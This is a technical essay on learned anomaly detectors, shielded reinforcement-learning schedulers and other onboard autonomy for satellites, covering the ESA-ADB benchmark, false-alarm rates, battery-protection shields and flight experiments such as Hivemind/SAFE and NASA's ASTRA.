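*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest public test of whether software can detect anomalies in spacecraft telemetry. The benchmark, ESA-ADB, began with a survey of ESA's spacecraft operations engineers, who named missions with anomalies that fixed limits handle badly. The team chose three satellites but dropped one because it had only eight anomalies, all trivial to detect. The other two, Mission1 and Mission2, each supplied more than 700 million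 data points. A detector has to monitor 58 of Mission1's 76 telemetry channels and 47 of Mission2's 100. The remaining channels, such as counters and status flags, only provide context.

To protect the missions' privacy, the team removed all names, rescaled the readings and stretched the timelines by an undisclosed factor, so the 14 years of Mission1 and the 3.5 years of Mission2 are longer than the real periods. Developers also can't use their knowledge of physics, because they don't know whether a channel is a battery voltage or a wheel speed.

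ESA's anomaly reports were a poor source of labels. They were written for human readers, usually gave approximate times and only a few of the affected channels, and often left out familiar problems. The machine-learning team therefore went through the whole signal with the operations engineers and marked the start and end of each event separately for every channel. They then ran several detectors to look for events everyone had missed, and corrected the labels over several rounds. Some errors surely remain, and the end times are less reliable than the start times because long disturbances often fade gradually.

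The labels separate anomalies, which are unplanned and unwanted, from what Kotowski and colleagues call rare nominal events. These are unusual but expected changes, such as manoeuvres, calibrations and eclipses. The same change in the readings can be either. For example, a reset is a rare nominal event if operators commanded it and an anomaly if nobody did. Mission1 contains 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events. Mission2 contains 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events, so a detector that flags everything unusual on Mission2 will mostly flag normal operations.

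### From a forecast to an alarm

Telemanom, a detector that NASA engineers designed for spacecraft telemetry, forecasts telemetry values and raises alarms based on the forecast errors. It makes its forecasts with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier values. For ESA's data, Kotowski and colleagues trained the network only on normal telemetry, to forecast the next 10 values of a channel from the previous 250. Mission1 has one sample about every 30 seconds, so the network forecasts the next five minutes from roughly two hours of history.

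When the real readings arrive, the software averages the absolute differences between them and the forecasts. It smooths these errors over time, because a single large one may only be noise. It then sets a threshold from the recent errors:

$$\epsilon = \mu + z\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the smoothed errors and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The software tries several values of $z$ and selects the one that best separates a few large errors from the rest. It merges neighbouring errors above the threshold into one alarm.

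Suppose the errors on a channel average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005. With $z$ = 4, the threshold is 0.04, and an error of 0.1 raises an alarm. On a very quiet channel, the mean might be 0.001 and the standard deviation 0.0002, which gives a threshold of 0.0018, so even a harmless error of 0.003 would raise an alarm. To prevent this, Telemanom's original code ignores every smoothed error below 0.05. That floor was much too high for ESA's data, so Kotowski and colleagues tested Telemanom-ESA, which has no floor, and Telemanom-ESA-Pruned, which has a floor of 0.007. They chose 0.007 after looking at errors in the training data and call the choice highly subjective.

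The size of the forecast error depends on how predictable the readings were, whether or not the spacecraft is in danger. A model can't predict from two hours of quiet telemetry that operators are about to command a manoeuvre, so when the manoeuvre starts, the forecast fails just as it would if a thruster had stuck open. A change in how often a sensor reports can also look like a fault. On three days in Mission1's training data, rapid changes in the sampling rate left small gaps that many algorithms flagged, although nothing was wrong.

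Commands are the obvious missing information. Kotowski and colleagues gave the network some of them when it monitored all the channels, but a network can only learn the effect of a command that appears often enough in its training data. Switching the detector off around every planned manoeuvre is risky because a real anomaly can occur close to one. In Mission2, one came directly before a similar-looking commanded event. ESA's engineers would accept a false alarm the first time a new kind of operation occurs, as long as the detector learns from their correction. None of the 20 algorithms the team considered could explicitly learn this way.

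### Scoring a detector

A simple count of correctly labelled samples would be misleading, since less than 2 per cent of the samples belong to any labelled event. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 98 per cent accurate. ESA-ADB counts events instead. Recall, $R$, is the share of labelled events that the detector found, and a single overlapping alarm is enough to find one. Precision, $P$, is the share of its detections that match a labelled event, with a correction:

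$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}\cdot TNR, \qquad F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

$TP$ is the number of correctly detected events, $FP$ is the number of false detections, and $TNR$ is the share of normal time during which the detector raised no alarm. One continuous alarm from the first day to the last would overlap every event, so the detector would have perfect precision and recall without the correction, which reduces its precision to zero.

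The $F_{0.5}$ score combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. For example, precision of 0.999 with recall of 0.424 gives a score of 0.786, while swapping the two values gives 0.479. ESA's engineers asked for this weighting because each false alarm takes time to investigate and operators soon stop using a system that raises many of them.

The benchmark ranks detectors by this score first. It breaks ties by whether they identified the right subsystems and channels, then by whether they repeated alarms, and finally by how well they timed them. The engineers judged an early alarm more harshly than a late one, because an operator who checks the telemetry and finds nothing yet will treat the alarm as false. These priorities suit mission control, but timing would have to rank much higher for an onboard detector that has to stop a spin before the battery drains.

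### What the detectors achieved

Kotowski and colleagues trained the detectors on the first half of each mission and tested them on the second, once with all channels and once with a small group of related channels. The table gives the highest-scoring detector in each test, counting anomalies and rare nominal events together.

| Test | Best detector | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
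| Mission1, 6 channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission1, all channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission2, 11 channels | Windowed iForest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission2, all channels | GlobalSTD5 | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

Recall in the first row is low because it also counts the rare nominal events that the detector missed. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only the anomalies, recall rose to 0.862 and the score to 0.968. The detector had found 25 of 29 anomalies and only about three of the 36 rare nominal events, which is close to what operators want. This result depended mostly on the hand-picked floor, without which precision on the same six channels was 0.148.

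That result did not carry over to the full set of Mission1's channels. A precision of 0.050 means up to 19 false detections for each correct one. Each additional channel adds another chance of a false alarm, and because the channels depend on one another, an error in one often spreads to unrelated ones.

The table's high score for Windowed iForest on Mission2 is misleading. Windowed iForest looks for short stretches of data that a few random splits can separate from the rest. It found nearly all the rare nominal events, most of which are large and sudden, but none of the four real anomalies in that test. With all channels, the best detector on Mission2 was GlobalSTD5, which uses no neural network and flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the channel's normal mean. The unpruned Telemanom-ESA found every real anomaly there, but its precision on anomalies alone was 0.001,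 or roughly a thousand false detections for each real one.

Later methods score higher, although they weren't all tested on the same task. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry in ESA's public competition on Mission1. The pipeline cut each channel into short segments and computed statistics such as the mean, variance and slope, and each segment's resemblance to fragments of known anomalies. Separate models then analysed each channel, and a final model combined the results. The entry placed first, with a score of 0.931, on the part of the hidden test data for which competitors could see their scores during the contest, and third, with 0.853, on the rest.

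Their later comparison shows how hard it is to choose settings in advance. A variant that scored only 0.856 on the visible part reached 0.900 on the rest, so the variant with the best visible score was not the best on the rest. The competition also required detectors to find rare nominal events, which it counted as anomalies. A high score therefore means that a system is good at finding unusual telemetry, but an operator who wants alarms only for faults could still receive many unwanted ones.

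These models learned from labelled anomalies, which a new mission doesn't have. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) use no labels in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*. They retrain their detector every month and set its threshold with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how often very large values should occur. The detector starts making predictions in the second month and scored 0.700 on Mission1 and 0.698 on Mission2 when tested in strict chronological order. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares both approaches on ESA-ADB and finds that models trained on labels perform better overall, while simpler models trained without them have competitive precision and need much less computing.

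ESA also has a benchmark from OPS-SAT, a small satellite it flew so that outside teams could test new software in orbit. According to Allegrini and Pompei, this benchmark too relies on cutting telemetry into segments and summarising each with a few statistics, a method that needs little enough computation to be attractive for an onboard computer. Good results on selected segments do not show that a detector will work on continuous telemetry, where nearly every decision it makes is about a healthy spacecraft.

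### Nine false alarms a year

The rarity of real faults makes even a very accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector makes one decision per hour for a year, 8,760 in total, and two real faults occur, each within a single hour. It detects 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the normal hours. The expected numbers are:

$$\text{true alarms} = 2 \times 0.9 = 1.8, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 8{,}758 \times 0.001 \approx 8.8$$

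$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{1.8}{1.8 + 8.8} \approx 17\%$$

If each false alarm put the spacecraft into safe mode for three days, the mission would lose about 26 days a year. Three days is plausible for a deep-space mission, given that interplanetary spacecraft take about 56 hours on average to recover.

Detecting more faults barely changes the proportion of alarms that are real, which would be 19 per cent even with perfect detection. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent instead would raise it to 67 per cent, which supports the emphasis ESA's engineers place on precision. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, one decision a minute would produce more than 500 false alarms a year.

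A persistence count, which requires consecutive alarms, would mainly remove false alarms caused by random noise and leave those caused by normal operations. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur about once a century, but a manoeuvre that lasts three hours can make the forecast wrong for all three. The count would also miss the short faults in this example, which last only an hour.

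### What an alarm should be allowed to do

The harm from those nine false alarms depends on what an alarm can trigger. If it only alerts the ground, operators have nine extra cases to investigate and the spacecraft continues its work. Alerting only the ground suits a new detector with an unknown error rate, but it delays the response. A message about a draining battery is of little use if the battery is empty before the next contact.

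Letting the detector save extra telemetry adds little risk and makes faults easier to investigate. Spacecraft usually can't send every reading to the ground at full rate, but an onboard buffer can hold the last few minutes in detail, and an alarm can trigger a save before newer data overwrite them. The flight software should limit the storage these records use and keep the earliest one from being overwritten. Otherwise, a detector that keeps raising alarms could fill the storage or replace the record of the original fault with hours of data about its consequences.

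With the third permission, the alarm can request a limited response, such as putting one instrument on standby. If each false alarm stopped an instrument for two hours, nine a year would mean 18 hours of lost instrument time. The command gateway should accept only a few prepared responses, check each against the spacecraft's current state, and end the response automatically unless a conventional monitor confirms the problem. Stopping something is not always the careful choice, as with the ground contact that CASPER deleted on EO-1. Switching off a heater can also freeze propellant.

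A limited response also has to affect the right equipment. When Kotowski and colleagues tested Telemanom-ESA-Pruned on all of Mission1's channels, they found that, on average, only about 40 per cent of the subsystems it flagged had been affected by the event. A detector like this could reasonably trigger a request for more telemetry, but it would be a bad way to choose which unit to switch off.

Triggering safe mode does not require choosing a unit, because safe mode works without a diagnosis. It is also the permission under which false alarms do the most harm. The example's figure of 26 lost days is based on false alarms falling at random times, but many will come during manoeuvres and unusual observations, which are often the most valuable parts of a mission. Juno lost the rest of a flyby when it entered safe mode, and a spacecraft that abandons its braking manoeuvre at a planet may never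 enter orbit. So even a permission that only adds caution can cause a mission to lose the observations it was built for.

One way to limit the lost time is to let the detector trigger safe mode once, then withdraw its permission to do so until ground operators restore it. The example mission would then lose about three days, instead of 26, to a detector that has drifted out of date. The fixed monitors could still start safe mode at any time.

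The learned detector should not be able to silence the fixed monitors. If it had learned to recognise manoeuvres, it could suppress the limit alarms that manoeuvres trigger, but it could also suppress alarms for real faults. Suppose the fixed monitors catch 80 of 100 faults and the learned detector catches 90. If either can raise the alarm, together they catch at least 90, and 98 if their misses are independent. If the detector can veto the monitors, both must detect a fault to raise an alarm, so they catch only 72 if their misses are independent, fewer than the 80 the monitors catch alone.

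A mission could not rely on benchmark scores to avoid this mistake. Windowed iForest had the best score in its Mission2 test but missed every real anomaly, so a team that gave it a veto because of that score could have lost all the warnings that mattered. If a planned manoeuvre requires a wider limit, operators can change the limit in the manoeuvre's command sequence, for a fixed time and after a review, without involving the learned detector.

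### The case for learned diagnosis

False alarms are a reason to restrict detectors, but slow diagnosis can interrupt a spacecraft's work. Fixed responses can keep the spacecraft safe without identifying the fault, and it then waits while operators interpret the telemetry. Onboard software that could identify the failed part might let the spacecraft isolate it and continue working.

Mansell, in *Deep Learning Fault Protection Applied to Spacecraft Attitude Determination and Control*, describes a way to train such software without a collection of real faults. Simple models trained on normal telemetry raise a flag when a reading no longer fits the normal pattern. A simulator then produces many kinds of faults and records which flags each one raises, and in what order. An LSTM learns to infer the probable fault from these sequences. A final step uses decision theory to choose a recovery action,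 weighing each option by its outcome under every fault that might be present. Mansell validated the method on data from LightSail 2, a small satellite that tested a solar sail. The simulator's accuracy limits the diagnosis, because a real fault that it simulates incorrectly will produce an unfamiliar sequence of flags.

*Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems* (2025), a study from the Politecnico di Milano, directly compares learned classifiers with conventional checks. It injects faults such as drift, spikes and stuck values into the signals of a simulated attitude control system. The conventional detector monitors the size and variance of each signal, so it easily detects a sensor that is stuck or has stopped sending data. But separating all the fault types with fixed thresholds would require tuning so specific to the simulation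 that it would have little practical value. The study concludes that learned classifiers work best as an addition to the classical checks, which is also the safer arrangement.

Limited computing power need not rule out running a learned detector on board. *Transformers for Orbit Determination Anomaly Detection and Classification* (2024) points out that most of the heavy computing takes place during training, which engineers can do on the ground. In *Anomaly Detection Using Deep Learning Respecting the Resources on Board a CubeSat*, Horne (2023) built a detector using data from a small satellite in a laboratory, where a malfunctioning component disturbed the temperatures. The detector had better precision and recall than fixed limits, and it used little enough memory on an ordinary microcontroller to run beside the existing control software.

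SigmaZero, a neural network that classifies anomalies in a spacecraft's navigation, has run in lunar orbit. The American company Advanced Space developed it for the US intelligence research agency IARPA and uploaded it to CAPSTONE, a small satellite that also tested a neural manoeuvre planner. Advanced Space (2024) says SigmaZero is meant to find the cause of an error as well as detect it, so that the spacecraft can respond correctly.

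Navigation software on a spacecraft commonly uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the spacecraft's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If the spacecraft makes a manoeuvre the filter doesn't know about, the measurements start to disagree with the predictions. A sensor failure has a similar effect but needs a different response, so a classifier that could tell the two apart would be useful. In the test on 29 January 2024, Advanced Space gave SigmaZero simulated data containing a small unmodelled manoeuvre. CAPSTONE sent the network's output to the ground, and it exactly matched the result the company had computed on Earth.

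The match shows that the network ran correctly on the flight computer. The test gave no detection rate, because it used one simulated case, and no false-alarm rate, because SigmaZero did not process months of ordinary navigation data. Mansell's validation used real flight data, and Kotowski and colleagues measured error rates on years of it, but the detector did not control a spacecraft in either case.

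A mission could measure the false-alarm rate in shadow mode, in which the detector makes decisions from live data but nothing acts on them. After a year of hourly decisions with no false alarms, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate would still be about three a year, even if every hour were independent. Measuring the detection rate would take far longer at two faults a year, so engineers would also have to inject simulated faults into the detector's copy of the telemetry, without letting them reach the monitors that protect the spacecraft.

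## Managing power and storage with a checked learned scheduler

A scheduler can do harm more directly than an anomaly detector, whose alarm does no harm until another component acts on it. The scheduler decides what the satellite does next, and each choice turns the satellite, uses energy or fills storage. On EO-1, the planner CASPER made these choices with a model that engineers had written. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder instead train neural networks to make them. They add a shield, which is a filter that blocks choices likely to drain the battery or spin the reaction wheels too fast. They have tested the networks and shield together at length in simulation.

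### Scheduling as a series of decisions

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, in *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, treat scheduling as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next and the scheduler observes only part of that situation. The state of their simulated satellite includes its orbit, attitude, battery charge, wheel speeds, free storage and list of requested targets. The network receives most of this state, but only the next 32 targets. It also receives the times of the next eclipse and the next ground station pass.

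The network then picks one of 35 actions. The satellite can photograph any of the 32 targets, charge its battery by turning the solar panels towards the Sun, send stored images to the ground, or fire its thrusters to slow the reaction wheels, which gain speed as they absorb outside torques.

The reward for a photograph is the target's priority, a number between 0 and 1. The other three actions earn nothing, so they are useful only because they make later photographs possible. During training, the network tries actions in a simulator for up to 20 million steps, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward:

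$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, set to 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less. A run ends early if the battery is empty or a wheel exceeds its maximum speed, with no further penalty. The network learns to avoid draining the battery only because it earns no more rewards once the run ends.

The shields do not guard against full storage, because it does not end a run and just prevents new photographs until the satellite has sent some data down. The flight software still has to protect ground contacts and the storage reserved for health data. Sending data is only one of the 35 actions, so the network could skip a contact that operators need, much as CASPER deleted one on EO-1.

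### How a shield works

Harris and Schaub (2020), in *Spacecraft Command and Control with Safety Guarantees using Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied shields to a satellite that scans the ground directly below it. According to Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, their shield guarded the battery charge and wheel speeds, keeping the satellite out of unsafe states and bringing it back to safe ones. Such shields need a simplified model of how the satellite's condition changes, and in some early work experts chose the model's probabilities by intuition. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, calculated them from simulations instead.

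Their satellite has four modes, one for charging, one for slowing the wheels and two for imaging, and it chooses a mode every three minutes. The charge must never fall below 20 per cent, and the wheel speed must never exceed 80 per cent of its maximum. Reed and colleagues write this rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events:

$$\varphi_S = \mathcal{G}\,\neg(p_1 \lor p_2)$$

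$p_1$ is true when the charge is too low, and $p_2$ is true when the wheels spin too fast. $\mathcal{G}$ means "at every moment", so the formula requires that neither is ever true.

A full simulation of a satellite has far too many variables for a computer to check every possible state. The safety model therefore keeps only the charge, the wheel speed and how fast the satellite is turning, and divides their ranges into 100 cells. For each cell and mode, Reed and colleagues ran the simulator 10,000 times from random starting conditions within the cell. They counted how often the satellite ended up in each of the other cells and used these frequencies as probabilities.

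The simplest shield looks one step ahead. It permits a mode if the probability of landing in an unsafe cell is below 5 per cent. This can lead the satellite into a cell that is safe for the moment but has no safe way out, so a second design, the two-step shield, works backwards from the unsafe cells:

1. Mark every cell that breaks a limit.
2. For each remaining cell, keep only the modes with a probability below 5 per cent of leading to a marked cell.
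3. If a cell has no modes left, mark it too.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are no new cells to mark.

A third design, the Q-optimal shield, calculates the lowest achievable probability of breaking a limit during a longer period. It permits a mode if that probability would still be below the threshold after the satellite used the mode.

In operation, the network picks a mode, then the shield looks up the satellite's current cell in the finished table. If the table does not permit that mode, the shield substitutes a safer one. Reed and colleagues had to accept some risk because the traditional method, which requires every possible outcome to be safe, never found a permissible action in their tests.

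### Results with and without shields

In the main test, the satellite had to photograph at least five targets while alternating between the two imaging modes. Reed and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each arrangement, with 90 choices per simulation over about three orbits. They trained some networks on the imaging task alone and others on both the task and the safety rule. The table gives the results without a shield and with the two-step shield. The other two designs performed almost the same.

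| Training goal | Shield | Completed the task | Broke a safety limit | Spacecraft failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging only | None | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Imaging only | Added after training | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imaging and safety | None | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Imaging and safety | Added after training | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Imaging and safety | Present during training too | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0% |

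The shield prevented every failure but left some imaging tasks unfinished. It left fewer unfinished when used with the network that had already learned the safety rule. In successful runs, the shield replaced about four of that network's 90 choices, compared with 13 for the network trained on imaging alone.

Training with the shield present made the network depend on it. The shield then replaced more than half of the network's choices, and the network completed fewer tasks. Reed and colleagues had not penalized the network for these corrections. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub later found, in *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking*, that penalizing each correction during training led to more reward and fewer corrections in testing.

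The 1.4 per cent failure rate without a shield depended heavily on how the team wrote the reward. An earlier formula, which rewarded only completing the task and not progress towards it, produced a network that lost 38.9 per cent of its simulated spacecraft after the same amount of training. Both formulas described the same task and safety rule. Engineers who rely on training alone for safety could therefore make a spacecraft much more dangerous with a seemingly minor change to the reward.

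Networks also have to work for much longer than their training runs. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained theirs on runs of three orbits and tested them on runs of 90, or about six days. Without a shield, 49.8 per cent of the test runs reached the end. With the three shields from Reed and colleagues, 99.8 to 100 per cent did, and with a handmade shield of a few simple rules, 99.67 per cent did. The shielded satellites collected less reward per orbit but more in total because they lasted longer.

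They also trained a network in a simulator where the battery and wheels practically never reached their limits, so training gave it no incentive to charge. Without a shield it lasted 2.38 orbits on average, while with any of the four shields at least 99.5 per cent of its runs reached the end. A shield can therefore protect a satellite from a scheduler that has learned nothing about safety, but the three computed shields replaced about 37 to 38 per cent of this network's actions. When there were many targets, the network also earned less reward than the other networks, because the shield often made the satellite charge while it was passing over valuable targets.

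Six days is short compared with a mission of several years. If 99.8 per cent of satellites survive each six-day period, about one in ten will fail within a year. A real satellite would normally have fault protection to catch some of these failures, but in the simulation an empty battery ended the run.

### What the guarantee assumes

Reed and colleagues state that their shields give probabilistic guarantees that hold for the safety model. Even within that model, the shields guarantee less safety than the satellites achieved in tests. The one-step and two-step shields allow a risk of just under 5 per cent at each choice. A satellite that took this risk 90 times in a row would have about a 1 per cent chance of staying within its limits, since $0.95^{90} \approx 0.01$. The satellites in the tests did far better because most choices carried much less risk than the shield allowed.

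The cells introduce another error. Suppose one cell covers charges from 20 to 40 per cent, and an observation uses 0.8 percentage points. If the simulated starting charges are spread evenly over the cell, only 4 per cent of the runs will end below 20 per cent, so the shield will permit the observation everywhere in that cell. But a satellite that starts the observation at 20.5 per cent will certainly break the limit. Smaller cells reduce this error but require more simulations.

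The model can also be too cautious because it records the overall wheel speed but not the direction of the stored momentum. The shield therefore has to allow for unfavourable directions even when the actual one is harmless. Reed and colleagues suspect this caution is why their three designs behaved so similarly.

A more serious weakness is that the network, the safety model and the tests all used the same simulator, Basilisk. If Basilisk overestimates how fast the battery charges, the network will learn to charge too little, the shield will allow this, and both will pass the tests. Telemetry from a real satellite could reveal the error. The shield is not learned, so it follows the ECSS advice against mitigating machine learning with more machine learning, but it can still have the same fault as the network.

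### A battery before an eclipse

Unlike the three-variable safety model, the handmade shield uses the time until the next eclipse, when the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow and its panels produce no power. A simple version of the shield's rule shows how a shield can look ahead.

Consider a satellite with a 100 watt-hour (Wh) battery that should never hold less than 40 Wh. It is about to enter a 35-minute eclipse, during which it will use 40 watts. The energy it needs beforehand is:

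$$E_{\text{needed}} = 40 + 40 \times \frac{35}{60} \approx 63.3 \text{ Wh}$$

The battery holds 75 Wh, and the scheduler requests three observations that use 5 Wh each. The first would leave 70 Wh and the second 65 Wh, so the shield allows both. The third would leave 60 Wh, which is too little, so the shield blocks it. The satellite comes out of the eclipse with 41.7 Wh.

A shield that compared only the current charge with the 40 Wh floor would have allowed seven observations. The satellite would have entered the eclipse with 40 Wh and left it with 16.7 Wh.

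The handmade shield also subtracts the panels' expected output before the eclipse starts. With ten minutes of sunlight left and 30 watts from the panels, this would be 5 Wh, enough to make the third observation acceptable. But the satellite collects that energy only if its panels face the Sun, and the observation itself may turn them away.

### When the battery has aged

Batteries lose capacity with use. Suppose the battery in the example can now hold only 80 Wh, but nobody has updated the shield. If the satellite's charge gauge reads 75 per cent, the shield calculates a charge of 75 Wh when the battery actually holds 60 Wh.

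The shield allows the first observation, as before. The battery then holds 55 Wh, which the gauge shows as 68.75 per cent. The shield calculates that a second observation would leave 63.75 Wh, just above the 63.3 Wh it requires, and allows that too. Its arithmetic is correct throughout, but it overestimates the stored energy each time. The satellite enters the eclipse with 50 Wh and leaves it with 26.7 Wh, far below the floor.

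An incorrect charge estimate has the same effect on a healthy battery. Spacecraft can estimate charge by adding up the current into and out of the battery, so a small sensor error accumulates. On a 28-volt system, an error of 0.1 amperes adds up to 14 Wh in five hours. The shield could then be using an estimate of 75 Wh when the battery holds 61 Wh. The scheduler uses the same estimate, so the error is a common-cause failure.

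Nagano and Schaub, in *Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, tested a shielded network on satellites with faults absent from its training. The shield forced the satellite to charge when the battery charge fell below 25 per cent and to slow the wheels when any wheel exceeded 70 per cent of its maximum speed. Safety was much worse when the battery retained 40 per cent or less of its original capacity, and nearly all of the failures in those cases happened during eclipses.

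A floor set as a percentage of capacity protects less energy as the battery ages. In the worked example, 25 per cent of a 100 Wh battery is 25 Wh, enough to supply 40 watts through a 35-minute eclipse. If the capacity falls to 40 Wh, 25 per cent is only 10 Wh, which lasts 15 minutes at the same load.

Nagano and Schaub also found faults that the shield cannot overcome by ordering the satellite to charge. When they made one of the two most important reaction wheels uncontrollable, the satellite often failed to turn its panels towards the Sun. With 400 times the normal friction, one wheel used so much power that the battery could not support the satellite's actions during eclipses. Faulty measurements of the wheel's speed did much less harm, although they occasionally kept the satellite from slowing its wheels when it needed to.

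They suggest training the network with faults included and telling it which faults the satellite has detected. Both might improve the schedule after a known fault. An undetected error in the charge estimate would still mislead both the scheduler and the shield.

### Load shedding with its own voltage measurement

Load shedding, which disconnects less important equipment to save power, can protect a satellite when its charge estimate is wrong only if it does not rely on that estimate. It needs its own measurement of battery voltage, ideally from a separate sensor in the power system. Voltage falls as the battery empties, whatever capacity the scheduler's software assumes. Heavy loads also lower the voltage, so it is better suited to setting a final safety limit than to planning observations.

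In the example with the aged battery, the battery would reach a voltage limit corresponding to about 35 per cent charge 33 minutes into the eclipse. The healthy battery would never reach that limit, because it leaves the eclipse at 41.7 per cent. Disconnecting the payload then, two minutes before sunrise, saves little energy at first. The main benefit comes afterwards, when the payload stays off and the battery can recharge before the next eclipse without new observations draining it.

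The fault protection response should be able to switch off the scheduler's own computer along with the payload, and leave the radio receiver, the main computer and essential heaters on. The scheduler must not be able to turn this equipment back on, because it would rely on the same wrong estimate that caused the problem. Operators should restore the equipment instead, or a conventional rule should do so after the voltage has stayed high for some time.

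Unlike the shield's order to charge, load shedding does not require the satellite to turn, so it can extend the life of a satellite with a broken wheel. The satellite will still need sunlight on its panels to survive.

### Hivemind and SAFE in orbit

In August 2026, three American companies announced a flight that similarly separated the scheduler from the check. The scheduler was Hivemind, an autonomy program that had previously flown aircraft. Its maker, Shield AI, has no connection with the shields described above. Hivemind ran aboard a NOVI Space satellite and balanced imaging, spacecraft health, battery charge and pointing. A second program, the Sedaro Autonomy Framework for the Edge (SAFE), checked its commands. Shield AI (2026) says that over 24 hours the satellite carried out 189 commands generated by Hivemind and approved by SAFE, about one every eight minutes. The satellite led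 a group of six, but the other five were virtual.

SAFE predicts what a command will do by simulating the spacecraft on board. Sedaro (2025) had announced a first test on a NOVI satellite in April of the previous year. In that test, according to Sedaro, the onboard computer ran 150 simulations covering the satellite's orbit, environment, attitude control, flight software logic and power system. They ran at more than 200 times real time, so simulating a 95-minute orbit would take under half a minute.

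The simulation should need fewer cautious assumptions than a table of 100 cells, because it can start from the satellite's current charge and attitude and include the actual time of the next eclipse. But it has the same weakness with an aged battery. Unless someone updates the simulator's battery capacity, SAFE can predict a safe eclipse for a satellite that is about to run out of power.

The 189 approvals are evidence that the two programs could operate the satellite together, but not that SAFE is a good check. Shield AI does not report how many commands SAFE refused, so SAFE might have stopped many dangerous commands or approved everything it received. A better test would give SAFE commands that engineers know are dangerous, prevent the satellite from carrying them out, and count how many SAFE approves.

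The company also does not describe the fault protection below SAFE, such as whether an independent voltage limit could disconnect the payload. It does not say whether the version of Hivemind on the satellite was a learned function or used rules and conventional optimisation. The operators' role is also unclear. SmallSat News (2026) reports that Hivemind needed no real-time intervention from the ground, while Shield AI credits NOVI's operators with verification and validation. They may have reviewed the plans or set limits in advance, but neither account gives details.

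In a second experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's simulators scheduled the satellite's activities without Hivemind. Shield AI says this increased the rate at which the satellite started contacts through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points, but doesn't give the earlier rate. All these results are claims by companies that sell the systems, and no independent team has published a check of them.

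### NASA's ASTRA

NASA's Autonomous Satellite Technology for Resilient Applications (ASTRA) is better understood as conventional autonomy, like CASPER, than as a learned function. It is sometimes mentioned alongside learned systems because NASA describes it as onboard "thinking". In *ASTRA*, Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues describe software that reasons with knowledge and models of the satellite, including a digital twin, which is a model updated with live sensor readings. They built it on G2, a commercial program for real-time expert systems, and describe no training on data or in simulation.

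ASTRA flew on LizzieSat-1, a satellite of about 100 kilograms that Sidus Space launched in March 2024. It has its own processor, separate from the computer that runs the flight software, and the design allows it to operate the satellite only when Sidus permits it. Version 1.0 only monitored the satellite, receiving telemetry and reporting the satellite's status, and did not control the power system.

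Version 2.0 added power management. It forecasts the battery's charge from the current loads and planned activities. If it predicts that the charge will fall too low, one part of the software selects the least important loads, and another sends the satellite's main computer a request to switch them off and records the reason for ground operators. ASTRA's limit has to stay above 27.9 volts, the satellite's lower operating limit, so that ASTRA acts before the satellite reaches that voltage.

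Underwood and colleagues report that version 2.0 passed its tests on an engineering unit on the ground. One secondary goal was a mode in which ASTRA commands the satellite, subject to permission from Sidus, but they report no flight result for it. The main achievements in orbit were activating the payload, communicating with it and updating its software.

Announcements about the project describe ASTRA as having more authority than this. NASA said in 2024 that it planned for ASTRA to monitor the battery system and optimise it autonomously for the rest of the mission. Satellite Evolution's *Sidus Space announces an additional contract award for NASA ASTRA* says that ASTRA's operations centre would manage the power system through Sidus's mission control, so each command would pass through the ground. None of these accounts documents ASTRA switching off a load in orbit on its own.

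The planned design would also need a separate low-voltage cut-off. ASTRA's requests travel from its processor over an Ethernet link to the main computer, so a crash or a broken link would stop its load shedding, possibly when the battery is low. Underwood and colleagues say the proven flight software can run the satellite without ASTRA when caution is required. If that software, or a circuit in the power system, measures the voltage and opens the switches itself, the battery remains protected if ASTRA fails.

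## Neural attitude control on InnoCube and an AFRL CubeSat

On InnoCube, a small German satellite, a neural network turned the spacecraft by setting the torque of its reaction wheels once per second. This is the highest degree of authority a learned function can have. A learned scheduler, by comparison, chooses what a satellite does next but leaves the turning to conventional software. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *LeLaR* and believe it was the first time an AI-based controller had turned a spacecraft in orbit. An earlier project on ESA's OPS-SAT planned to let a network adjust a conventional controller's commands, but tested the full control loop only in simulation and on the ground.

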